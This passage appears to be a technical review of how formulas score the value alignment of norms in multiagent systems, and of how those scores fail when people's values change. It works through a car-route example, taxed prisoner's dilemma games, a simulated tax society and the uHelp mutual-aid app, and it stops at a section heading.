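# Fixed Values in Numerical Measures of AI Alignment, and What They Miss When Values Change

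## How a degree of alignment is computed and which parts are held constant

Value alignment is the problem of getting a system to act in accordance with the values of the people it affects. The system may be an AI program or a set of rules under which many people and programs deal with one another, such as a tax code or the terms of an online market. Researchers on multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies such groups of interacting agents, have proposed formulas that measure the alignment of a set of rules with a value on a scale from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the rules strongly promote the value, a score near −1 means that they work against it, and 0 means that they do neither. A designer can use these scores to compare two sets of rules, or have a computer search through thousands of candidates for the best one.

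An alignment score depends on what people value, and people's values change, sometimes over generations and sometimes because of the rules being evaluated. Most published formulas account for neither kind of change. To show where they leave it out, this section examines the parts of the formulas, starting with a small example that introduces the terms.

### A car trip with two values

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver choosing between a short trip through a congested city centre and a highway trip that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. The driver cares about two values, efficiency and sustainability. A value here is an abstract standard by which people judge actions and states of the world, and it can't be used to compare the routes until someone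 attaches a measurement to it, called its grounding. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel consumption, both written as negative numbers because less of each is better. The city route gets −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway gets −2.1 and −1.2.

The driver thinks efficiency is twice as important as sustainability, so the value weights are 2 and 1. The city route then totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6, and the highway totals 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. The highway has the higher total, even though the city route scores better on efficiency. The driver's value system consists of the values, their groundings and their weights.

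Suppose the roads stay the same but the weight on efficiency rises from 2 to 3. The totals become −7.4 for the city and −7.5 for the highway, and the choice flips. (It changes at a weight of about 2.67.) Or suppose the roads stay the same but the driver starts using "sustainability" to mean the exhaust that people living along the road breathe in, rather than the fuel the car uses. Then the second number for each route measures the wrong thing.

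The last term, "norm", means a rule imposed on a group that changes what its members may do or what their actions lead to. A toll on the city centre and a ban on through traffic are both norms. The formulas that follow score a norm by the trips, incomes or other outcomes that result once it is in force.

### Averaging over every path

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a 2019 workshop, gave the definition that much of the later work builds on. It models the world as a set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to another. A state describes the world at one moment. If a person with x euros receives a salary, the next state is one in which they have x plus the salary. A norm changes the state that an action leads to. Under a 20 percent income tax, receiving the salary leaves the person with x plus 0.8 times the salary.

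Values are represented as preferences between states. For a person α and a value v, the function Prf compares two states, s and s′, and returns a number from −1 to 1. The number is positive if α prefers s′ to s with respect to v, negative if α prefers s, and 0 if α is indifferent. Someone who values equality between men and women will prefer a state with equal pay to one in which women earn less, but their preference with respect to equality should not depend on whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000. Sierra and colleagues therefore ground each value in a set of relevant properties, written Φ_v, and make the preference depend on how far each state satisfies them. They leave to future work how to turn the properties into a number.

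A path is a chain of moves, each starting where the last one ended. To score a norm, one takes the world as the norm has altered it, lists all its paths, evaluates Prf at every step of every path, and averages:

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf over all steps of all paths) ÷ (total number of steps)

Suppose a norm allows two paths. The first has one step, which the person rates +0.6, and the second has three steps, each rated −0.2. The ratings sum to 0, so the norm scores 0. Longer paths count for more in this formula because they contribute more steps. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the definition to AI systems but averages within each path first and then across paths, which gives the same norm a score of (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. The two formulas agree whenever all paths have the same length.

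Nobody can list every path in a world of any real size, so Sierra and colleagues propose Monte Carlo sampling, in which they draw many paths at random, cut them to a fixed length, and average over the sample. They treat every move as equally likely, though they acknowledge that this is untrue of real agents, who choose their moves. They also mention refinements they did not pursue, such as giving more weight to states in the distant future.

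Measuring alignment for several values or a group of people requires combining individual preferences, and Sierra and colleagues only name the functions that would do this. A plain average works, and it gives the same result whether one combines over values or people first. With other functions the order can matter, so two analysts may reach different group scores from the same individual preferences.

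### Scoring only where a path ends

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, simplified the measure. They drop the comparison between pairs of states and grade single states instead. Each value v gets a function f_v, which gives a state −1 if it strongly opposes the value and +1 if it strongly promotes it. The score of a set of norms N is the expected grade of the state in which a path ends:

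Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v(final state of a path under N) ]

For financial equality, they base the value on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The function is f = 1 − 2 × Gini, so a society with a Gini index of 0.3 gets a grade of 0.4. When several values matter, another function, F_V, merges their grades into one, as the weights 2 and 1 did for the driver.

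Scoring end states instead of steps can change a norm's score. Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe throughout, so no step changes its safety and the norm scores 0. The norm "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The slow norm scores higher, but 0 is an odd score for perfect safety. It results from a formula that rewards improvements in safety and ignores the level. In Montes and Sierra's end-state version, the slow norm would score 1 if the designer graded the safe state at +1.

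The system designer writes f_v. Montes and Sierra write that, in modelling values through concrete goals, "we grant complete control on the meaning of values over to the system designer". The designer decides what equality requires once, before the first path is simulated, and the agents do not work it out for themselves. Montes and Sierra hope that later work will derive f_v automatically from the setting, but the function would still be written only once.

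### What carries no date

These formulas represent time as steps along a path, but Prf is the same function at every step, and f_v evaluates the end of the path by a standard fixed at its start. If ten steps stand for ten years of a tax regime, the model evaluates year ten using the idea of equality from year zero.

The state of the world changes at every step, but the standard used to evaluate it stays fixed. The set of values, the grounding function (Φ_v or f_v), the rule that merges several values (including its weights) and the group of people whose preferences are averaged all lack a time index. The group is treated as fixed even though, over ten years, some members will have died or moved away and others will have joined.

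The formulas could mathematically allow for changing values, because a state can include facts about what people currently value. Montes and Sierra describe the state as holding all the information there is about the system, so f_v could be defined to grade each state by the idea of equality people hold in it. None of these papers does this, and doing it would require a model of how ideas of equality shift from state to state, which is much harder to write than a Gini index. Sierra and colleagues instead postulate that their social world has a fixed ontology, meaning a fixed inventory of the kinds of things in it.

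The formulas handle variation between contexts well. Montes and Sierra point out that equality can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores at home, so each setting gets its own f_v. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want to go further and let a driver's weights favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. Such a rule varies with place but stays the same over time.

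Recent work still uses the fixed form. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines alignment as an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), with no time index. Some researchers who use fixed measures acknowledge the limitation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose method learns groundings and weights from data, acknowledge that a static dataset will not adapt to "the evolving nature of values". Barez and Torr list changes in norms and individual values among the things their formalism cannot track. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) explicitly calls for moving beyond static preferences and fixed utility.

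### Why researchers hold values fixed

One reason comes from psychology. Both Sierra and colleagues and Montes and Sierra take their idea of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that most of those they analysed also relied on Schwartz. They find this understandable because his theory has good empirical support and a structure that suits machine implementation.

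According to Schwartz, there are ten basic values, and they are universal. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) explains that they are universal because they help people cope with challenges every human group faces: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social life, and the survival and welfare of groups. On this theory, no new values can appear. Only the relative importance of the ten can change, and it changes in a pattern because some of them reinforce one another and others conflict.

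Schwartz's theory justifies only one of the four undated parts of the formula, the fixed list of values. It does not justify fixed weights, because it allows the relative importance of values to change. A definition that Schwartz gave with Wolfgang Bilsky in 1987 includes people's ordering of their values by importance, but this is not among the four features that Montes and Sierra list from Schwartz as relevant to their model. Nor does the theory justify a fixed grounding. If a value transcends specific situations, as Schwartz holds, its concrete meaning has to come from somewhere else. Some psychologists add that people's values settle before adulthood and change little afterwards, but van de Poel cites studies that found later change after migration, education or a financial crisis. The survey evidence needs a separate discussion.

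A better reason to hold values fixed is that it keeps the computation tractable. Montes and Sierra use their score as the target of an automated search. The program keeps 100 candidate sets of norms, combines the better ones for up to 500 rounds, and simulates 500 paths for each candidate it scores. This is routine computing with a fixed f_v. If values could change, the designer would need a second model to predict how each set of norms alters what people value, and the search would favor norms that score well because of that model's errors.

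Even fixed values are hard to infer from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their learning method on simulated drivers in a road network inspired by Shanghai's. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort about a third and efficiency about two thirds. From the driver's routes, the method inferred weights of roughly 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. It still predicted 95 percent of the driver's preferences between routes, because fast roads also tend to save fuel and different weights can produce nearly the same choices. If the inferred weights change from one year to the next, an analyst therefore cannot be sure that the driver's values changed.

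The remaining reason for holding preferences constant is to make scores comparable. Sierra and colleagues define the relative alignment of two norms as the score of the first minus the score of the second, which makes sense only if both scores are based on the same preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues similarly assume that everyone in a society shares one grounding, so that the learned weights of different people are comparable. They acknowledge that this assumption fails in some societies, such as multicultural ones.

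This last argument shows that each comparison needs a single standard, but not that the standard has to be the one people held when the designer wrote the function. That would be a strange choice for a system that runs for decades. McKinlay and colleagues use the example of honour, which centuries ago could oblige a man to fight a duel. People still understand honour as a value, but many countries now outlaw duelling.

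### Five kinds of value change and their places in the formula

Value-sensitive design and similar approaches face the same difficulty, because they ask a team to establish the relevant values early and then build the technology around them. In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) observed that this literature had paid little attention to how values may change once people adopt and use a technology, and proposed a taxonomy of such changes. *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), which van de Poel co-wrote, describes five types of value change with examples. Each type fits naturally into the formulas above.

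| Type of change | Example | Where it would enter the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability, which became a core value in the design of energy technology only with the energy transition | The set of values gains a member, which needs its own grounding and weight |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Mental health, after studies found that the noise of wind turbines harmed people living nearby | The set of values in this one model gains a member, and the states may need a new variable, here noise |
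| Priorities shift | Car designers give more weight than before to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians, relative to that of people in the car | The weights, or the merging function F_V |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy, once mostly a matter of having a room of one's own, now commonly a matter of data | The grounding: a different f_v, or different properties in Φ_v |
| The specification of a value changes | Animal welfare, after the European Union outlawed battery cages | The grounding again, at the level of concrete requirements |

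The last two rows are both represented by the single function f_v, although Van Der Weij and colleagues separate what people understand by a value from the requirements that engineers derive from it. The battery cage ban is itself a norm, so in the formula it changes both the set of norms and the way people spell out animal welfare. An analyst could easily record one change and miss the other.

The same change can be classified in more than one way. Van Der Weij and colleagues remark that the car example would also fit the last row. The weights have changed if the designer lists occupant safety and bystander safety as two values, but the grounding has changed if the designer lists one value called safety. The drivers, cyclists and cars are the same in both descriptions, so which constant changed depends partly on how the model divides up values.

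The five types don't include a change in who belongs to the group. If older members leave and younger ones with different priorities arrive, the group's average preference shifts even though nobody has changed their mind. Van de Poel comes close to this case when he turns from psychological to sociological accounts, which treat values as shared by a culture and so allow for a change in how many people hold a value. McKinlay and colleagues identify it as a change in who a system's stakeholders are.

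### A score with two dates

A(s|t) denotes the alignment of a system's behaviour at time s, judged by the values that people hold at time t. The papers above do not use this score, which serves here only to keep track of the two times. To compute it with Montes and Sierra's method, one takes the norms and behaviour of time s, simulates the paths, and grades the end states with the groundings, weights and group of people of time t.

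With a launch at time 0 and a review at time 1 there are four scores. A(0|0) is the score on launch day. A(1|0) is what a measure with fixed values reports at the review: new behaviour, old standard. A(1|1) judges the new behaviour by the values people hold by then. A(0|1) is hindsight, the kind of judgement people make today about the duels of earlier centuries. The full change in the score splits in two:

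A(1|1) − A(0|0) = [A(1|0) − A(0|0)] + [A(1|1) − A(1|0)]

The identity holds because A(1|0) cancels. The first bracket is the behaviour part, in which the system's behaviour changes and the standard is held constant. The second is the values part, in which the standard changes and the behaviour is held constant.

An example with invented numbers shows why the split is useful. A country grounds equality in the distribution of income and scores itself with Montes and Sierra's function, 1 − 2 × Gini. At time 0 the Gini index of income is 0.40, so A(0|0) = 0.2. Ten years later it has fallen to 0.35, so A(1|0) = 0.3. By then people think of equality as a matter of wealth, and the Gini index of wealth is 0.70, so A(1|1) = −0.4. The full change is −0.6, of which +0.1 comes from behaviour and −0.7 from values. An office that kept the old grounding would correctly calculate modest progress, while one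 that had updated its grounding without saying so would correctly calculate a steep fall and might look for a policy that caused it.

A weakness of this split is that its two parts depend on the order of the changes. Switching the standard first and the behaviour second gives [A(0|1) − A(0|0)] + [A(1|1) − A(0|1)]. If the Gini index of wealth was 0.72 at time 0, then A(0|1) = −0.44, the values part becomes −0.64 and the behaviour part +0.04, while the total stays at −0.6. Price statisticians face the same ambiguity when they choose between last year's shopping basket and this year's. A sensible approach is to state the order used. The order in the first formula has the advantage that its behaviour part is what existing measures already calculate.

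Scale is the more serious problem. A score of 0.3 on an income-based scale and a score of −0.4 on a wealth-based scale both lie between −1 and 1 because both scales were rescaled to fit that range. Montes and Sierra chose a common range to make values easier to compare, and called the specific bounds a matter of convenience. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of any weighting depends on the units of the things weighted. Part of a change in alignment attributed to a change in values may therefore come from the choice of scale. The sign of the change, or the ranking of two norms before and after the values change, is usually more reliable than the size of the change.

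The two brackets are also less independent than they look. If the system's behaviour between time 0 and time 1 changed what people value, the second bracket includes one of the system's effects, labelled as a change in people.

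## A tax on a repeated game: how the ranking of norms changes with a player's idea of equality

Sierra and colleagues illustrate their measure with a small game in which the meaning of equality can change while the norms, payoffs and players' choices stay the same. Any change in the score then comes from the change of grounding.

### The game and its taxes

The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two players, α and β. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 6, and if both defect, each gains 3. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. The state of the world is the pair (x, y) of the players' totals so far.

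Sierra and colleagues compare three norms. Under n0 nobody pays tax. Under n1, which they call incremental taxing, a player pays 3 on a gain of 6 and 5 on a gain of 9, and nothing on smaller gains. Under n2 a player pays a third of every gain. The tax money leaves the game, so what remains in each round is this:

| Round | n0 | n1 | n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
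| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Under n1, two cooperators earn no more than two defectors, so a player who noticed this would have little reason to cooperate. Sierra and colleagues do not model such reactions, since their players choose at random from the available moves, whatever the tax.

They then give four formulas for how much α likes a move from (x, y) to (x′, y′), one for each way α might understand equality. Inequality in these formulas is the gap between the two totals divided by the larger total.

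- Strict equality: inequality before the move minus inequality after it.
- Equality without sacrifice: α's proportional gain, (x′ − x)/x′, multiplied by 1 minus the inequality after the move.
- Relative gain: half of α's proportional gain minus half of β's.
- Self-interest: α's proportional gain alone, whatever happens to equality.

Sierra and colleagues describe relative gain as a preference for personal gain on condition that equality doesn't fall, but their formula can give a positive value when equality does fall. If α defects from (6, 6) against a cooperating β and nobody pays tax, the state becomes (15, 6). Inequality rises from 0 to 0.6, and the formula gives +0.3.

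For each reading and each pair of playing styles, they sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds. When α always cooperated and β chose at random, strict equality ranked n1 first, with n0 and n2 tied behind it. Self-interest gave the order n0, n2, n1. The other two readings showed no difference between the norms. Strict equality favoured n1 in every set-up where one player's move was fixed. When both players chose at random, no norm ranked above the others under any reading.

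### One round by hand

Sierra and colleagues published the rankings without the scores, so we need to work through a round to see how large the scores are. Suppose both players hold 6, α cooperates, and β is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A norm's score is the average over β's two possible moves.

| Norm | State if β cooperates | State if β defects | Strict equality | Self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
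| n0 | (12, 12) | (6, 15) | (0 − 9/15) ÷ 2 = −0.30 | (6/12 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25 |
| n1 | (9, 9) | (6, 10) | (0 − 4/10) ÷ 2 = −0.20 | (3/9 + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.17 |
| n2 | (10, 10) | (6, 12) | (0 − 6/12) ÷ 2 = −0.25 | (4/10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.20 |

The norms rank n1, n2, n0 under strict equality. Under self-interest the order reverses to n0, n2, n1, even though the taxes and the play are the same.

One might object that self-interest isn't an idea of equality at all, and that a player who adopts it has simply dropped the value. But equality without sacrifice gives exactly the same three numbers as self-interest here, because α gains something only when β cooperates too, and then the totals are equal. So the reversal also occurs between two readings that both care about equality. (Relative gain gives half the strict scores, and hence the strict ranking.)

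The hand calculation puts n2 ahead of n0 under strict equality, while the published ranking has them level, because of the starting totals. Inequality is a ratio, so a flat one-third tax doesn't change it if the tax has applied to everything the players own. In the worked round, each player's first 6 was untaxed. If they had earned it under n2, they would hold 4 each, and a defection by β would lead to (4, 10), with the same inequality of 0.6 as under n0. Self-interest is also a ratio, but there Sierra and colleagues rank n0 above n2. They don't state what the players start with. A small starting sum would fit both results, which makes the starting sum another constant that affects the ranking.

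Suppose α holds strict equality at time 0 and equality without sacrifice at time 1, while n1 stays in force. In the dated notation, A(0|0) = −0.20 and A(1|1) = 0.17. Behaviour hasn't changed, so A(1|0) is also −0.20, the behaviour part of the change is zero, and the values part accounts for the whole rise of 0.37. An official who watched only the score of n1 would report an improvement, but n1 has gone from the best of the three norms to the worst, because the scores of n0 and n2 rose more, by 0.55 and 0.45.

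All three rose because the two readings use different parts of the range from −1 to 1. From equal totals, strict equality can't give more than 0, since no move can make equal players more equal. Equality without sacrifice can't give less than 0, since totals never fall.

### A tax society with two values

Montes and Sierra ran a larger experiment, in which a computer searched for the best norms instead of ranking three given ones. Their society has 200 agents, with starting wealth drawn at random between 0 and 100. At every step, the model sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40. Each group pays tax at its own rate into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 percent, and each group receives a set share of it. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The norms set the chance of catching them, which can't exceed 50 percent, and the fine they pay on top of the tax.

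Equality has the grounding described earlier, 1 − 2 × Gini. Fairness here means that evaders end up poor, and its score is twice the share of evaders in the poorest group, minus 1. This narrow idea of fairness leaves out how the other 190 agents are treated. Before any tax, the society scores 0.34 on equality and −0.59 on fairness.

Montes and Sierra searched for norms with a genetic algorithm of the kind described earlier, scoring each candidate set on the state reached after ten steps. They ran the search for each value alone and for the product of the two scores. They call two values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if both score at least d. To find the norms under which the values are most compatible, they ran a further search that maximised the lower of the two scores.

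| | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for the product | Most compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader (%) | 44 | 45 | 31 | 45 |
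| Fine (%) | 61 | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Score on equality | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Score on fairness | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The equality norms lower the Gini index to about 0.03, but they leave most evaders among the richest agents. The fairness norms fine evaders no more heavily. Montes and Sierra attribute the fairness norms' success to the heavy taxes on the upper groups, where uncaught evaders collect, and the large payments to the middle group, which has few evaders. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who lands there stays there. Many honest agents also end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

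If this society adopts the equality norms and its members later come to care only about fairness, the score of those norms falls from 0.95 to −0.28. If it adopts the fairness norms and its members later come to care only about equality, the score falls less, from 0.93 to 0.60. The size of the drop depends on which way the priorities change, and it can't be inferred from the score at adoption.

A complete switch is an extreme case. On a weighted average of the two scores, the equality norms are the best of the four sets only until fairness has about 17 percent of the weight. The product norms are best from there to about 69 percent, and the fairness norms are best above that. A designer who expected even a modest move towards fairness would do better to accept an equality score about a quarter of a point lower at the start.

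### Running the search again

When priorities change, the designer can replace outdated norms by changing the objective and running the search again. This corrects the choice of norm. After a switch to fairness, a new search would find something like the fairness norms, and in the repeated game α would replace n1 with n0.

Some research covers replacing norms while a system runs. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) starts from the observation that a system's objectives and their priorities keep changing. In one of its examples, a 10 km road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and the designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. A car that obeys the limit needs 40 minutes, so a supervising program that compares results with the objective can detect that the limit is too strict and relax it.

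One can also do the search in advance. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends this for users whose preferences change, because a system that adapts a single policy after each change behaves badly while it adapts. Searching in advance produces a coverage set, a collection of policies that contains a best one for every weighting of the objectives. In the worked round, a coverage set for mixtures of strict equality and self-interest needs only n0 and n1. The one-third tax isn't the best norm for any of these mixtures, though it looks like a sensible compromise.

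A coverage set handles only new weights on objectives that somebody has already listed. The *Practical Guide* gives an example of a change it does not cover. A traffic controller treats pollution as one objective until someone looks at a map and sees high levels around a school. The designers then have to split the objective in two and solve a different problem. A new reading of equality is the same kind of change, unless the designers anticipated it.

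Montes and Sierra had no need to consider a society that changes its values partway through, and their search assumes that wealth starts out uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. A society that switches from equality to fairness after ten steps under the equality norms starts from nearly equal wealth, with most evaders at the top. The published fairness norms may not be the best ones from there, so a new search has to begin from that state.

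The bigger problem is that the designer has to find out that values have changed. In the speed-limit example, the supervising program checks whether cars clear the road within 35 minutes. If the residents stop caring about travel time and start caring about noise, it will still report success. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method by Riad and Golpayegani that creates norms at run time for several conflicting objectives, but this method also takes the objectives as an input. In the two tax examples, the agents' behaviour couldn't reveal a change of values, because α and β move at random and the members of the tax society don't make decisions based on values.

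*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) proposes letting the people affected flag undesired behaviour while the system runs or afterwards. Their complaints are useful but ambiguous. A complaint about the tax may mean that the tax fails by the old standard or that the complainer has a new one, and these problems need different fixes. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of design patterns for systems of AI agents, leaves adapting to values that change at run time for future work.

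### Scores under different readings

Suppose the designer does notice, runs the search again and wants to report whether things have improved. The old norms scored 0.95 and the new ones score 0.93. This difference can't show a slight decline, because one score measures equality and the other measures fairness.

A worse mistake is to get the direction of a change wrong. Before any tax, the society scored 0.34 on equality. If people now care about fairness, the equality norms score −0.28. An office that compared these two scores would conclude that the tax had made matters worse, although it raised equality from 0.34 to 0.95 and fairness from −0.59 to −0.28. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, found the same pattern in a different setting. They consider a firefighting robot that weighs several moral theories and trusts some of them less when judging one option than when judging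 another. When the weights differ between options, a broad class of methods can rank one option above another that every theory ranks higher. They see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend present in every group disappears when one pools the groups. They don't think it is always a fault, but it plainly is one for a designer comparing two dates.

Grading equality and fairness on the same range, from −1 to 1, does not make their scores fully comparable. In the tax society, the best norms found for each value improve on no tax by 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness. The most compatible norms score 0.74 on both, but they achieve about 66 percent of the available gain in equality and 88 percent of the gain in fairness. The weight at which one set of norms overtakes another also depends on the scale. If Montes and Sierra had halved every fairness grade, the equality norms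 would have kept their lead until fairness carried about 29 percent of the weight instead of 17. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same point about weighted sums of moral theories: if one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight.

Philosophers and economists have looked for a principled way to make such scales comparable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* treats comparing two people's utilities and comparing two moral theories as formally the same problem, and recommends rescaling each set of scores to have the same variance. A simpler method, which *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-min normalisation, rescales each set so that the best option always gets one fixed number and the worst another.

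Max-min normalisation, which gives the best norm 1 and the worst 0, produces a sensible answer in the worked round. The score of n1 falls from 1 to 0 when α gives up strict equality. But the answer depends on which norms are on the list. Suppose a fourth norm confiscates every gain, leaving both players at 6. Strict equality gives this norm 0, the best score of all, and equality without sacrifice also gives it 0, which is now the worst. After rescaling, n1 rises from 0.33 to 0.67 when α gives up strict equality, so adding a norm that nobody would adopt has turned a decline into an improvement. Rescaling by variance fails in the same way, with n1 moving from slightly below the average of the four norms to slightly above it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an account by one of the researchers who looked for a principled rescaling, concedes that in a certain sense the work failed.

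It is safer to treat the numbers as giving only an order. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment with a value as an ordering and treats a numerical function as just one way to represent it. On that view, it is meaningful to report that n1 fell from first place to last, but not that its score rose by 0.37. Orderings don't help someone who must trade one value against another, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues themselves use weighted sums when they combine values.

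A designer can still make every comparison within a single reading if the simulated outcomes were saved along with the scores. Rescoring old outcomes by a new standard takes very little computation compared with a new search. In the tax society, replacing the equality norms with the fairness norms raises fairness from −0.28 to 0.93 and lowers equality from 0.95 to 0.60. Whether that exchange is worth making depends on how much the members of the society now care about each value, which these scores don't measure.

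## The uHelp mutual-aid app: a community redefines fairness

The designers of uHelp, a phone app for mutual aid, talked to their users about fairness, whereas nobody asked the players in the tax game what equality meant to them. The answers depended on which users they talked to. The app, developed at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona, helps people find someone in their own social network to cover a shift at work, say, or lend chairs for a party. A community of single mothers adopted it first. They wanted to keep out greedy members who would ask for help and never offer any, so for them fairness meant balanced give and take.

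Later the designers discussed the app with volunteers who help older people with daily tasks. The older people usually don't volunteer themselves, so requiring balanced give and take would have shut out the people the group exists to help. These volunteers took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, use uHelp as the running example for a way of representing values that people can revise. They add two further changes as illustrations. In one, the app compares how often a member asks for help with how often others choose her to help. It counts members who volunteer repeatedly but are never chosen as takers and blocks their requests, so the designers start counting offers instead. Suppose a member has offered help six times, been chosen once and asked for help three times. She has taken three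 times as much as she gave if the app counts the times she was chosen, but given twice as much as she took if it counts her offers.

In the other illustration, the mothers see how the older people's volunteers think about fairness and like their view. They decide that their own helpers should also share the work evenly.

Of these changes, only the mothers' adoption of an even workload alters what one group means by fairness. Counting offers corrects a bad measurement, since the mothers wanted balanced give and take before and after. In van de Poel's taxonomy, the first is a change of meaning and the second a change of specification. The mothers and the older people's volunteers disagreed with each other, but nobody in either group had to change their mind. Yet each of these differences gives fairness a new grounding, and a score computed with it can jump in every case.

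### A taxonomy that can grow

Osman and d’Inverno represent a value as a taxonomy, a diagram in which arrows run from general ideas to more specific ones. Its label nodes contain words. "Fairness" is at the top, and below it are "balanced give and take", "balanced division of labour" and "fair reward". Its property nodes contain conditions that a program can check, so they do the work of groundings, and they can only stand at the bottom. uHelp has three of them:

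- p1: a member's requests for help are proportionate to her offers of help.
- p2: a member's requests are proportionate to the number of times others chose her to help.
- p3: the distribution of tasks over volunteers differs from an even one by less than a set tolerance.

Fair reward has no property node yet, so a program can't score it. Osman and d'Inverno accept that some ideas will stay abstract for a while. They also let a node have several parents, because a concept like equal treatment is a specific form of both social justice and equality.

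In Osman and d'Inverno's model, each node can have an importance, which in their example runs from −1 (the group opposes it) to 1. They require importance to be coherent, meaning that a parent's importance combines those of its children. The combining function has to meet three conditions: the order of the children doesn't matter, a parent has the same importance as its children if theirs are all equal, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. Any such function gives the parent an importance between those of its least and most important children. Osman and d'Inverno use the simple average. People then need to rate only some of the nodes, and a program fills in the rest.

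Someone may care a great deal about fairness while doubting every concrete version of it on offer. This state of mind seems fairly common, and a group that is rethinking a value may well be in it. Coherence rules it out, because if she rates each version 0.3, the average puts fairness itself at 0.3 too, which makes it a minor value for her.

Each community gets its own context-based taxonomy, which has the same nodes and arrows as the general one, but the community gives each node its own importance. In a revision, a new idea becomes a node in the general taxonomy, where every community can see it, and a community sets the importance of any node it has no use for to zero. The older people's volunteers give p1 and p2 an importance of 0 and p3 an importance of 0.9. The mothers, after changing their minds, give p1 0.8, p2 0 and p3 0.7.

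### One community's behaviour, three scores

The degree of alignment combines these importances with how well the community's behaviour satisfies each property:

A = (sum over property nodes of importance × satisfaction) ÷ (number of property nodes)

Osman and d’Inverno work through a community whose norms spread tasks very evenly, which gives p3 a satisfaction of 0.9, and whose incentives to volunteer are mediocre, which gives p1 a satisfaction of 0.5. With an importance of 1 for p1 and 0.5 for p3, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475. The same behaviour can be scored with the other two sets of weights:

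| Weights | p1 | p2 | p3 | Score without zero-weight nodes | Score with all three nodes | Score of perfect behaviour, without zero-weight nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Single mothers, revised | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.515 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Older people's volunteers | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The older people's volunteers give this community the highest score of the three if the formula leaves out nodes with zero weight, and the lowest if it counts them. Osman and d'Inverno define a context-based taxonomy as having all the nodes of the general one, and describe dropping the irrelevant ones as an optional step that makes the diagram easier to read. But they divide by two to get their own figure of 0.475, which means they have already dropped p2. Dropping nodes to simplify the diagram therefore changes the volunteers' score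 by a factor of three.

If all nodes count toward the score, every idea of fairness that one community adds to the general taxonomy lowers the scores of other communities that ignore it.

Osman and d'Inverno call the formula a weighted average, but it divides by the number of nodes instead of the total weight. Under the mothers' revised weights, a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Dividing by the total weight gives 0.63, 0.69 and 0.90 for the three rows, and nodes with zero weight no longer affect the score. (If some weights were negative, one would divide by the sum of the absolute values.) The drawback is that the corrected score doesn't fall when a group cares less about fairness as a whole. If the mothers halved both weights, the original formula would halve the score even though the community treats its members exactly as before, while the corrected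 one would leave it unchanged. The corrected version seems better for tracking how fair the community is, and a designer can use a separate weight for how much fairness should count against other values.

### A condition that runs backwards

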